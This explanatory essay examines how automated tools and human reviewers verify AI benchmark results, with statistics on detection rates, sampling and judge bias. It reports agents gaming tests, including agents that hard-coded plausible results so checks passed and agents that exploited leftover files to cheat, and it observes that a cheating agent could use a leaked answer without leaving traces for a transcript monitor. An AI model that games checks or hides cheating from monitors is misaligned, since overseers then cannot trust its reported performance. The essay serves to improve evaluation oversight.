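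They also compared ABA's findings with a set of repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed without seeing the audit. ABA, running on the earlier Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 issues that the repairs addressed, partly identified three more, and missed four entirely, including leftover installation files that allowed agents to cheat. This is the more informative result because the maintainers compiled the list of faults independently of the tool.

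Transcripts help, but they don't make the earlier audit redundant. Across eight benchmarks, ABA flagged 8.5% more tasks as major when it had transcripts, and only about half of the major issues it flagged with them had been flagged as major without them. BenchGuard also did better on ScienceAgentBench when it had the programs agents had written. On BIXBench it received only short summaries of the runs, and two of the five models found fewer issues with the summaries than without them.

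When Wang and colleagues removed all the flagged tasks, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. The top 15 had originally scored within five percentage points of one another, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

The corrected ranking also depends on which flags are counted. An agent called Warp climbed seven places when the team removed tasks with major or minor flags, but dropped four when they removed only tasks with major flags. Anyone who uses an audit to correct a ranking needs to decide beforehand how serious a flag must be to remove a task.

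Removing any group of hard tasks would raise scores, so higher scores don't confirm that the flags were right. Wang and colleagues checked whether ABA was just flagging the tasks that agents had failed. It had also flagged many that agents had passed, which counts against this, though seeing a failure may still have made ABA more likely to flag a task.

### Faults that the checker misses

High precision can hide a low detection rate, since a tool that flags only the most obvious faults will nearly always be right. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI's engineers had found 82 problems seriously faulty. Without the runs, ABA gave 21 of the benchmark's 500 problems a major flag and another 36 a minor one. With only 57 flags in total, it missed at least 25 of the 82 faulty problems, and at least 61 of them got no major flag.

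The comparison is a little unfair to ABA because the engineers used a different standard and had o3's failures to guide them. Without searching the web, ABA gave major flags to both faulty problems that OpenAI described in detail, including the pylint one. But a clean result from this kind of audit is weak grounds for certifying a task.

Supporters of automation can reply that at least they have begun to measure what their tools miss. The Terminal-Bench 2 and BIXBench comparisons used lists of faults that other people had compiled, and Mohl and colleagues graded a sample of what their scanner had accepted. Nobody could measure what the human screening of SWE-bench Verified had missed until OpenAI paid for a second review. This is a fair point, but it supports automated certification only where someone has measured what the tools miss, and nobody has done that for most of ABA's 168 benchmarks.

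### Shared blind spots

A model judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it judges. If an agent gives a wrong answer because of a common error in its training data, a judge from the same model family may have learned the same error and accept the answer. Running the judge on every transcript would then repeat the mistake, and the consistent verdicts could look like confirmation.

The tools described here provide only indirect evidence on this. The five models in the BIXBench audit came from three companies. Together they found 20 of the 24 issues, but they would have found about 23 if each had missed issues independently of the others. Some issues were evidently hard for all of them, including an ambiguous "frequency ratio" that no model identified even partly.

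Model families also seem to differ in which problems they detect. The two Claude models produced 30 of the 36 warnings about graders that ignored randomness, and only GPT-5.4 reported that a model judge was biased towards one way of solving a task. But models in the same family don't always detect the same problems. In ScienceAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a reference solution contaminated by test data, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the three models from other companies missed.

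A direct test would compare a judge's performance on transcripts from its own model family with its performance on another family's. Much of the material already exists, because Mohl and colleagues collected transcripts from GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, scanned them with the same two models and published the dataset. Someone would have to regrade the transcripts without seeing the scanners' output, because a fault that both the scanner and the grader missed would otherwise go uncounted.

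Until then, using judges from several companies is a sensible precaution. It raised the detection rate on BIXBench considerably, though it also produced more findings to sort. People also share blind spots. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors become attached to their own solutions and stop noticing the choices they never wrote down. A reviewer with the same training may make the same assumptions, but a model that didn't write the solution may notice what they missed, as with the two dropped samples. Human and automated checkers can therefore complement each other even if neither is more accurate overall.

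### Satisfying the rule without the claim being true

Publishing a rule lets others test it, but it also shows people what they need to satisfy. Some agents already exploit tests this way. In HAL's runs on CORE-Bench and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, they wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass. The deterministic check worked as written, even though the agents hadn't done the task.

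A transcript scan has the same weakness, because it can find only what the transcript shows. While developing their scanner, Mohl and colleagues planted the correct solution where agents could find it. The transcripts rarely gave clear evidence that an agent had used it. Often the agent had ignored the solution and worked honestly, and sometimes it failed. The scanner almost always flagged runs in which the team had told the agent to reveal that it had the answer. But an agent that was really cheating would have no reason to reveal this, and could use a leaked solution without leaving evidence in the transcript.

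This doesn't make published rules worse than secret ones. Critics can find the gaps in a published rule, and its makers can keep some of the planted faults private so that nobody can prepare for them. They can also add a different kind of check, such as searching the environment for the answer before the run instead of waiting for an agent to mention it. But the certificate has to match what the program checked, so "the scan found no sign of a leaked answer" is a much safer claim than "no answer leaked".

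### Validating the checker

Somebody still has to establish how often the checker is right, and that takes human work. The detection rate determines what a clean result means. Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of a benchmark's transcripts and the checker detects a share *s* of the affected ones. If people weed out any false alarms, the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is:

(1 − *p* × *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

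To be 95% confident that a fault affects fewer than 5% of transcripts, an evaluator with a perfect checker needs to check 59 transcripts and find no faults. The number rises to 119 if the checker detects half the faults, and to 239 if it detects 25%, as GPT-5.4 did for unclear answer formats. A program can easily scan 239 transcripts, but an evaluator who wrongly assumes that the checker detects half the faults will stop at 119 and certify the transcripts too soon.

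Mohl and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 confirmed faults to measure a detection rate usefully. If one transcript in ten has the fault, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. Even with a sample chosen to contain more faults, the team confirmed only 62 cases of visible answers, 20 of unclear formats, 19 of guessable tasks and 10 of failed tools. The graders also disagreed about what counted as a fault, so more reading would not remove all the uncertainty.

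Supporters of automation can answer that this work saves more effort than it takes. Reading 1,000 transcripts is a lot, but it is less than 5% of HAL's 21,730, and the readers can take their time. The saving depends on reusing the result. GPT-5.4 misinterpreted the τ²-bench customer because the team had developed the scanner on tasks without such conversations. A new benchmark may therefore need its own validation, as may a new version of the scanning model. Even the same model can give different verdicts when rerun. Mohl and colleagues measured agreement of 0.74 between repeated runs of one scanner, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

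The toolmakers themselves recommend combining automated checks with human review. Mohl and colleagues doubt that scanners can prove an evaluation free of problems, and recommend that people verify the flags. Precision for failed tools is 16%, so reviewers would have to read about six flagged transcripts for each real fault. Tu and colleagues want experts to judge BenchGuard's findings, and warn that its confidence scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such findings are right.

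## The case for dividing the work, and how many human checks it takes

Proponents of dividing the work want programs to handle the claims that programs can settle reliably. For example, a checker might certify a number only if it can recompute it. Human reviewers would handle everything else. They would also reread a sample of the claims the programs accepted, because otherwise nobody would know how often the programs certify false ones.

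The earlier example of 1,000 claims shows roughly how much dividing the work helps. The reviewer has time to check 300 claims and catches 80% of the false ones she reads. Suppose she first checks the 105 claims that the program flagged, then a random sample of 195 from the 895 it accepted.

| | Reviewer alone | Program alone | Work divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims caught | 24 | 60 | 55 |
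| True claims wrongly rejected | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Claims certified | 976 | 895 | 945 |
| False claims among those certified | 76 | 40 | 45 |

(Each column certifies every claim that nobody rejected.)

In the same time, she catches more than twice as many errors as she did alone, and no true claim loses its certificate. But she wrongly clears 12 of the 60 real errors that the program flagged. A team that worries more about false claims than about true claims losing their certificates could require a second reviewer to agree before anyone clears a flag.

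She would also learn how reliable the program's certificates are. She would find about seven errors in her 195 random checks, a rate of 3.6%, or 4.5% after allowing for the errors she misses.

### Which claims to send to people

Companies that run agents already divide the work in this way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. They could choose more than one method, and 74% reported using human checking, 52% model judges and 42% rule-based checks.

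Every interviewed team that used a model judge paired it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response. Teams sent the low-confidence responses to experts, and people checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

The survey is good evidence that the arrangement is workable, but not that it catches errors, because Pan and colleagues did not measure how many errors got through. They recruited respondents largely through professional networks and events, and those respondents were checking agents' everyday work, such as customer support, rather than claims in evaluation reports. Their abstract says that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but the figure comes from a question about which methods were in use, which can't show which method respondents depended on most.

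These teams add random checks because a checker can be confident and wrong. A cardiology study can be used to estimate how many errors confidence routing would miss. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. They split the answers into single claims, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then judged 300 of the claims the checker had accepted and disputed 11.

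A practising physician reviewed 100 of the 300 claims without seeing either model's verdict. The 100 were all 11 disputed claims and 89 chosen at random from the rest.

| | Claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated errors in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second judge disputed the claim | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) | 3 |
| Second judge agreed with it | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) | 6.5 |

Disputed claims were wrong twelve times as often as the others, so it makes sense to check them first. But about two-thirds of the estimated errors were in claims that both models accepted, because there were many more of those claims. A team that sent only the disputed claims to the physician would have found three errors and missed about six.

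Adding the two groups gives about 9.5 errors in 300 claims, a miss rate of 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Dividing the five errors found by the 100 claims reviewed gives a higher figure, 5%, because the physician read every disputed claim but less than a third of the rest. The estimate is rough, since it depends on two errors in the random group and on one physician, who had also approved the study's questions. The second judge was the model that had written the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes.

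A team can also use a claim's stakes to decide whether a person reviews it, so that every safety conclusion gets human review whatever the checker's confidence. This protects against the most harmful errors, but the team can easily misjudge the stakes of a small detail, such as a zero recorded for an ungraded episode. The team therefore has to trace each important conclusion back to the scorer and the records behind it.

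Random selection is the least efficient way to find errors, since most of the claims it picks are true, but it is the only one of these rules that measures what the checker misses. Reviewers may also work more carefully if they know that someone could recheck them. A team can combine all three rules if every accepted claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection, because it can then weight the results as Masimov and colleagues did.

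### Treating flags as leads

In the cardiology study, people also audited all 606 cases in which the checker had flagged a claim as wrong. Only 284 were real errors. The checker was mistaken in 235, and in the other 87 the claim followed a different source or a different edition of the guidelines. The system rewrote flagged claims without waiting for a person to review them, and 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final answers came from those rewrites.

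In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by treating automated flags only as leads. They audited nine HAL configurations for ways test answers could reach a model. Programs searched the web, compared test files with other files and scanned any transcripts that existed. The researchers counted a hit as a confirmed incident only after one of them had examined the source and established which benchmark, route and software version it concerned.

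In 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench tasks, 35 returned a page linked to the task among the first ten results, and seven led directly to the solution. But the team confirmed no case of an agent looking up an answer in the nine configurations it audited. It did confirm that answers had leaked through the prompts or test software in four of them. The team recorded missing evidence as "unknown", never as "clean", and did not conclude in any of its 27 assessments that a route was closed.

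Yang and colleagues were equally cautious about their own scorer, which looked for lines that a model had reproduced from the official fix. Of GPT-4.1's 84 outputs, they read the five that the scorer or a looser version of it had flagged, the 15 others that most resembled the official fix, and a random 20 of the remaining 64. They found three reproductions, only one of which the scorer had caught.

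The scorer caught one of the three reproductions, but the team's weighted estimate of its detection rate is 19%. Each output in the random group stood for 3.2 outputs, and the estimate implies that one of the two misses came from that group, since 1 / (1 + 1 + 3.2) = 0.19. With only three reproductions, the true rate could be almost anything, so the team drew no conclusions from the scorer.

### Decisions that stay with a person

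Some claims need a person because a program cannot know what their author meant. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a procedure for checking research results that AI systems produce in bulk, such as the 719 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Software does most of the checking, and a person decides at four points:

1. Before the checks, she states the claims, what would count as confirming them, and any interpretation that the software must not choose for itself.
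2. After the checks, she reviews how the software interpreted each claim. It helps her by describing in plain words what each check actually tested.
3. After a separate audit compares the checks with the claims, she decides what to do about each mismatch. She can order a new check, accept the mismatch with a label, change the claim openly, or stop and list what remains unproved.
4. At the end, she accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of which decisions were hers and which were the AI's.

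In one example, a claim states that the largest value of a certain function is 0.37. The true maximum is about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The software refuted the exact version, proved the rounded one, and left the choice to the author.

Evaluation claims can be just as ambiguous. A program can calculate the Generalist's accuracy on TAU-bench with or without counting ungraded episodes as failures, but someone has to say which figure the report refers to.

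Eigner and colleagues would have people focus on claims with several possible readings, disagreement between tools, inconclusive results or serious mismatches. They admit that if every tool misread a claim in the same way, the checks would not flag it. This could easily happen in their setup, where one AI model writes the instructions for all the tools. They ran only the software checks, on two short claims, so there is no evidence yet on how well people would decide at the four points.

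### How many clean checks are enough

The size of the human sample depends on how strong a statement it has to support. If a share *p* of the accepted claims is false, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean checks, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support "under 1%", it needs 300 clean checks. If it finds errors, it needs more:

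| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Checks needed for "under 1%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 |

The team must fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding checks until the result looks good enough, it will certify a bad checker more than 5% of the time.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of accepted claims once that number is much larger than the sample. The same 300 checks support the same statement about 10,000 claims or ten million, so sampling can keep up with automated evaluation when full review cannot.

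A reviewer who catches only 80% of the false claims she reads needs 375 clean checks instead of 300.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors occur independently, which is often false in evaluations. Suppose the 300 checks cover six runs on each of 50 tasks drawn from a large benchmark. If the faults are in the tasks, such as wrong answer keys, checking six runs of one task reveals little more than checking one run. The team then has about 50 independent checks, enough to support a claim of "under 6%".

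Finally, the result describes the whole pool and doesn't show whether any particular claim is true. An evaluation report may have only a dozen main conclusions, and a single false one could be disastrous. It makes more sense to read all twelve and sample the thousands of grades and transcripts they depend on.

### Correcting a judge's average

A labelled sample can also correct a score. Suppose a model judge passes 70% of 10,000 runs. People and the judge both grade another 200 runs drawn at random from the same evaluation, and the judge's pass rate is 6 points higher than the people's. The corrected estimate is 70 − 6 = 64%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023.

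Most work on model judges tries to make them more accurate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead accepts that judges are biased and uses the human labels to measure and remove the bias. The uncertainty that remains comes from two sources. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance for pass-or-fail verdicts, which in simpler notation is:

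variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m*

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate, *n* the number of runs that only the judge graded, *m* the number that people also graded, *d* the share of runs on which the judge and the people disagree, and *b* the judge's average error.

The interval depends on more than the 6-point error. If the judge wrongly passed 16 of the 200 labelled runs and wrongly failed 4, the net error is 12 in 200, or 6 points, but the judge disagreed with people on 20 runs, or 10%.

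- The first term is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000 = 0.00002.
- The second term is (0.10 − 0.0036) / 200 = 0.00048.
- The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 2.2 points.
- The 95% interval is 64% ± 4.4 points, or roughly 60% to 68%.

This assumes that the runs are independent, the human grades are right, and the sample is large enough for the usual normal approximation. Without the correction, the judge's result would have been 70% ± 0.9 points, a narrow interval that excludes the corrected estimate.

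Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human-labelled runs, so having the judge grade another million would barely narrow the interval. Without the judge, though, the margin from those 200 human grades would be about 6.7 points, and people would need to grade roughly 460 runs to match the combined result.

In this example, a judge that disagrees with people on more than about 23% of runs makes the combined estimate less precise than the human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight on the judge's scores when they add little information. With large samples, this makes the estimate at least as precise as the human grades alone.

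*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that correcting judge scores with very few human labels can do worse than using the human grades alone. Its software requires at least 15 labels, which is enough to run the calculation but would usually leave a very wide interval. In about 3.7 million simulated tests where no real difference existed, the corrected methods kept false positives at the intended rate, while ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores did not.

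The correction also applies only to the kind of runs that people labelled. In the example, the judge wrongly passed 16 of about 72 failed runs, or 22%. Suppose it makes mistakes at the same rates on a weaker agent whose true pass rate is only 20%. The weaker agent has more failures for the judge to pass by mistake, so the judge would report about 37%. Subtracting 6 points would still leave 31%.

To compare two agents, a team should therefore label runs from both, or estimate separately how often the judge errs on real passes and on real failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a correction that stays unbiased when the mix of runs changes, if an assumption about the judge holds. These methods can support the claim that an agent passed about 64% of its runs, but none of them identifies which runs the judge got wrong, so they can't establish that the agent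 passed a particular run.

### When errors are rare

As checkers improve, they make fewer errors for people to find. Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that this makes better models harder to audit. The paper's main theorems are about calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model errs at a rate ε (epsilon) and an auditor has *m* labelled examples. Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the average calibration error much more precisely than:

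(*L*ε/*m*)<sup>1/3</sup>

*L* limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change from one confidence level to the next. The uncertainty falls with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The uncertainty also shrinks as the model improves, but the calibration errors worth finding shrink faster. If the auditor wants precision in proportion to the error rate ε, the number of labels grows as 1/ε², so auditing a model with a tenth of the errors takes a hundred times as many labels.

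Detecting that something is wrong is easier, but still takes about 1/ε labels, where ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 500 labels, an auditor will probably see no errors. This result applies directly to evaluation claims. A random check of *m* labels misses every error 37% of the time when *m* × ε = 1 and 5% of the time when *m* × ε = 3, which agrees with the rule of three.

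The cube-root result fits evaluation claims less well. "The agent solved 62% of the tasks" is a claim about an average, which ordinary sampling theory covers. Wang calculates that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, accuracy differences can be detected down to 0.006, but calibration differences only down to about 0.028.

Wang also compares typical improvements on 11 benchmarks with the calibration limit and concludes that seven are too small to verify. If these are improvements in accuracy, as benchmark improvements usually are, the comparison uses the wrong limit. For SWE-bench Verified, the calibration limit is 0.112, but Wang's formula for accuracy gives a limit of about 0.04, which is smaller than the typical improvement of 0.05 to 0.15. The limits are also approximate, because the proofs don't determine the value of a constant that the calculations set to 1.

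The theorem matters more for confidence routing, which relies on the checker's confidence tracking its accuracy. Even then, a team rarely needs to know the calibration error at every confidence level. If it plans to accept all verdicts above 95% confidence, it can check 300 of them at random and apply the rule of three. Wang finds that letting auditors choose which confidence levels to test helps in a similar way, reducing the uncertainty to about √(ε/*m*), which no longer depends on *L*.

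Another of the theorems is that without true labels, no amount of judging by models can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error. The proof describes two situations in which a model gives identical answers with identical confidence but is well calibrated in only one, so no one can tell them apart from the model's output. This is a strong argument for keeping some human labels or another independent source of truth, such as stored records that a program can recount.

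Model judges can still be informative. The theorem concerns the worst case, and in Wang's own MMLU data, models were more often right when they were more confident. The second judge in the cardiology study also helped find errors, although establishing the 3.2% miss rate required the physician.

### Leaving people the hardest cases

Critics object that if programs settle the easy claims, people are left with the ambiguous and disputed ones, on which they are least reliable. The HAL audit gives this some support. Two authors working independently agreed on 90 of 117 detailed judgements, but on only four of the nine configurations when deciding whether and how a leak had occurred.

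This would weaken the opening example, which assumed that the reviewer recognises 80% of false claims whether or not the program has flagged them. If she recognises only half of the flagged ones, the total caught falls from 55 to 37. That is still more than the 24 she catches alone, but she now passes as true 30 false claims that the program had flagged. She may also lose her sense of what an ordinary transcript looks like if she sees only strange ones.

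Supporters can reply that routing doesn't make any claim harder to judge. It frees the reviewer from reading hundreds of sound claims and gives her more time for each difficult one. The random sample also keeps ordinary claims in her workload, 195 of her 300 checks in the example. If the team mixes these with the flagged claims and hides the program's verdicts, as in the cardiology study, it can measure her accuracy on both.

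Hiding the verdicts from reviewers has a drawback, since a flag often shows them where to look, as o3's failures did in OpenAI's second review of SWE-bench Verified. A team could ask reviewers for one verdict before they see the flag and another after, though this would take some extra time.

This reply deals with the loss of practice better than with the difficulty of the claims. Some claims will remain uncertain however much time the reviewer has, and she needs to be able to leave them uncertified. After discussing their disagreements, Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in four configurations, found none in a fifth, and recorded the other four as "not established".

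## Do people check when checking is optional?

The reviewer in the running example reads 300 of her 1,000 claims because she only has time for that many. A real reviewer's colleagues may never find out how many transcripts she opened, so she can often stop sooner, and coverage then depends on how many claims she chooses to check.

### When a check pays

Suppose she checks a claim only if she expects to gain by it. Checking then pays when:

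*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* her detection rate, *L* the loss she herself would bear if a false claim got through, and *c* the time, effort or money the check takes. The loss can include damage to her reputation or an uneasy conscience as well as money. The rule assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss and that false alarms cause no loss.

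If a check costs $100 and catches 80% of wrong claims, and each missed one loses the reviewer $2,000, she breaks even by checking a claim that has a 6.25% chance of being wrong. At 10%, she can expect to save $160 by checking, which is more than the check costs, so she checks. At 5%, she can expect to save only $80, so she doesn't.

That stopping point is sensible only if nobody else loses anything from an error. If a false claim costs everyone together $20,000 and the reviewer bears a tenth of that, a check is worth doing for the group whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.625%, but she checks only when it exceeds 6.25%. For a claim with a 5% chance of error, she declines to spend $100 on a check that would save the group $800 on average.

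How much this matters depends on where the errors are. Suppose 200 of her 1,000 claims look doubtful and 30% of those are false, while the other 800 look sound and 5% of those are false. The total is still 100 false claims. If she reads only the doubtful claims, she catches 48 errors, twice as many as she caught by reading 300 claims at random. But she misses the 40 false claims among the other 800. Checking all 800 would cost $80,000 and prevent about $640,000 of losses, nearly all of which would fall on other people.

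The same reasoning causes a problem when a program and a person divide the work. In the earlier example, 57% of the claims that the program flagged were false, so following up a flag is worth about $914 to the reviewer. Of the claims it accepted, 4.5% were false, so checking one at random is worth about $72 to her, which is less than the check costs. If checking were optional, she would follow up every flag but skip the random sample, because the sample mostly benefits the people who rely on the report.

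Adding a second reviewer may not help, because neither reviewer will check a claim if each expects the other to do it. For a claim with a 10% chance of error, a reviewer's expected gain from checking falls from $160 to $32 if a colleague will also check it and independently catch 80% of errors.

She can also choose how hard to look. Suppose a quick look costs $20 and catches 30% of errors:

| Chance that the claim is wrong | Expected saving from a full check ($100) | Expected saving from a quick look ($20) | Her best choice |
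| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $160 | $60 | Full check |
| 5% | $80 | $30 | Quick look |
| 1% | $16 | $6 | Neither |

At 5%, she can truthfully report that she checked the claim, although her check would miss 70% of errors. A team that counts checked claims would record full coverage.

All of this depends on how likely the reader thinks an error is, and her estimate may be far from the true chance. For example, few readers would have suspected that HAL's costs were doubled.

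### Optional verification in AI evaluation

Some leaderboards let submitters decide whether anyone will verify their results. TabArena ranks machine-learning models that use tables of data to predict things such as which bank customers will leave. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker et al., 2025) describes two routes for new entries. On both, the submitter supplies the results and the code, and confirms in writing that she has not manipulated them. On the fast route, the maintainers show the results on a separate leaderboard, away from the landing page, without recomputing any of them. On the slower route, they read the code and recompute a random sample of the results, and entries that pass go on the main leaderboard.

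Rerunning only a sample is reasonable because a complete rerun is so large. For a tuned model that can handle every dataset, it means testing 201 settings on at least nine splits of each of 51 datasets. That is more than 92,000 tests, and each can take up to an hour.

Submitters have a reason to ask for verification, since verified entries get a more prominent place and the maintainers do most of the work. We could learn a lot about how people weigh speed against credibility from a count of how many chose each route. The paper has no such count because it describes the launch. The team had run the first 16 models itself, and there would be no unverified leaderboard until somebody outside the team submitted an entry.

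AgentFairBench tests whether agents make different hiring, lending and medical decisions when only the name on a profile changes. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, define three labels for its leaderboard:

- **Verified** means that the maintainers reran the model on profiles they keep private.
- **Trace-only** means that they recomputed the scores from the submitter's stored decisions and looked for signs that private test material had leaked.
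- **Self-reported** means only that the submitter ran the protocol.

The paper carefully labels every result as self-reported, because its authors submitted them all and don't count themselves as independent. So no results had been independently verified at the start, even though a run costs less than $10 per model and anyone can recompute the scores from the stored decisions without calling a model. This doesn't show that outsiders declined to verify the results.

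The authors did check their own work and found a serious error. An early draft compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs on identical input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six numbers tend to be further apart than two numbers from the same source. With normally distributed noise, the average gap is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names had no effect.

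Recomputing the scores would have reproduced this mistake. The authors noticed it while building the benchmark, and they credit a reviewer of the first version with a related criticism of how they had measured the noise. Authors have more to lose than most reviewers if their main result is wrong, so they are among the people most likely to find checking worth the effort.

Outsiders also sometimes check when nobody requires it, as Liu did by recomputing HAL's results. Researchers can publish the errors they find, so they benefit from finding them even if the errors would never have harmed them. This gives them much more reason to audit a well-known leaderboard than a routine internal report.

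In the review by Bean and colleagues, only about half of the articles offered evidence for construct validity. This is the best guide to how often authors validate their work when validation is optional. The figure counts only what authors reported, so some may have done checks they didn't mention. On the other hand, the articles came from leading conferences, where authors could expect reviewers to ask for such evidence. The figure also doesn't show how many authors tested a model judge against human labels before relying on it.

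So far, the evidence on individual behaviour comes from data labelling, programming and fact-checking. Neither the two leaderboard papers nor three recent experiments on how people check automated work measured voluntary checking inside an AI evaluation team. A team could measure it fairly easily if its transcript viewer recorded who opened which run before signing the report.

### When rejecting a claim takes extra work

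The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 participants and is cited in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The researchers paid crowdworkers to judge ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. On each screen, participants saw a table from a report and the AI's supposed figure, and had to say whether the figure was correct.

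The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Participants who had to enter the correct value marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

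The abstract describes this as reduced engagement, but the results are consistent with a milder reading. When rejecting took more work, people made fewer rejections, both mistaken and correct. Beck and colleagues call the tendency to under-report errors weak.

Even a weak tendency to pass claims could matter for certification, because a wrongly rejected claim gets a second look, while a missed error goes into the report with a certificate. An evaluation team that requires a written explanation for every flag but not for passes gives its reviewers the same reason to pass claims. The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects.

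We cannot learn about coverage from this experiment, because every participant had to judge every figure. The experiment is also a poor test of whether higher stakes make people more careful. The bonus had no detectable effect, but a participant with an average chance of winning it could expect only 7.5 pence for the whole task.

Participants could have done better. Someone who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%. But much of the shortfall seems to come from a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of effort. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer who doesn't understand a claim has little to gain from checking it, because she is unlikely to catch an error.

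People may also look less hard when they think an error is unlikely. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI, and those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, and the one attempt to change expectations failed. Participants who began with three wrong figures judged the rest much like everyone else, though any who missed those first errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

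### Checks that miss the fault

In a study that required programmers to do only one check, almost all of them did more. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden fault in the other two. Participants had to get a pass before moving on, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

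The researchers followed what participants did in the 71 usable tasks with a hidden fault:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check, one after a generic check and one by reading and editing the code directly. In the terms used earlier, coverage was 92% (65 of 71), and participants found and fixed the fault in 43% of the checked tasks (28 of 65), so the share of faults fixed this way was 39% (28 of 71).

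In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance would not have returned to zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code.

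Participants rarely realised that they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault. Finding and repairing a fault takes time, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have been enough.

Interviews support the idea that people weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefits. The team had first talked to 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or after the system had done well for a while. One of the programmers later explained that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need as much effort. These are self-reports, so they may make the decisions seem more orderly than they were.

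The share of hidden faults fixed also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants saw how their solutions had done after the first three tasks, and the share of faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they were better at recognising what they had found, but they were no more likely than before to make an extra check.

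An obvious failure may briefly make people more suspicious. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, and across all the tasks it made no difference whether the visible failure came before or after the hidden fault.

The 92% is probably higher than an evaluation team could expect from optional review. The participants wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked, and they had no other work waiting. On the other hand, nobody would suffer if their code was wrong. The 39% is harder to generalize because it depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the refund task and 8% of those in another.

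### People who check heavily

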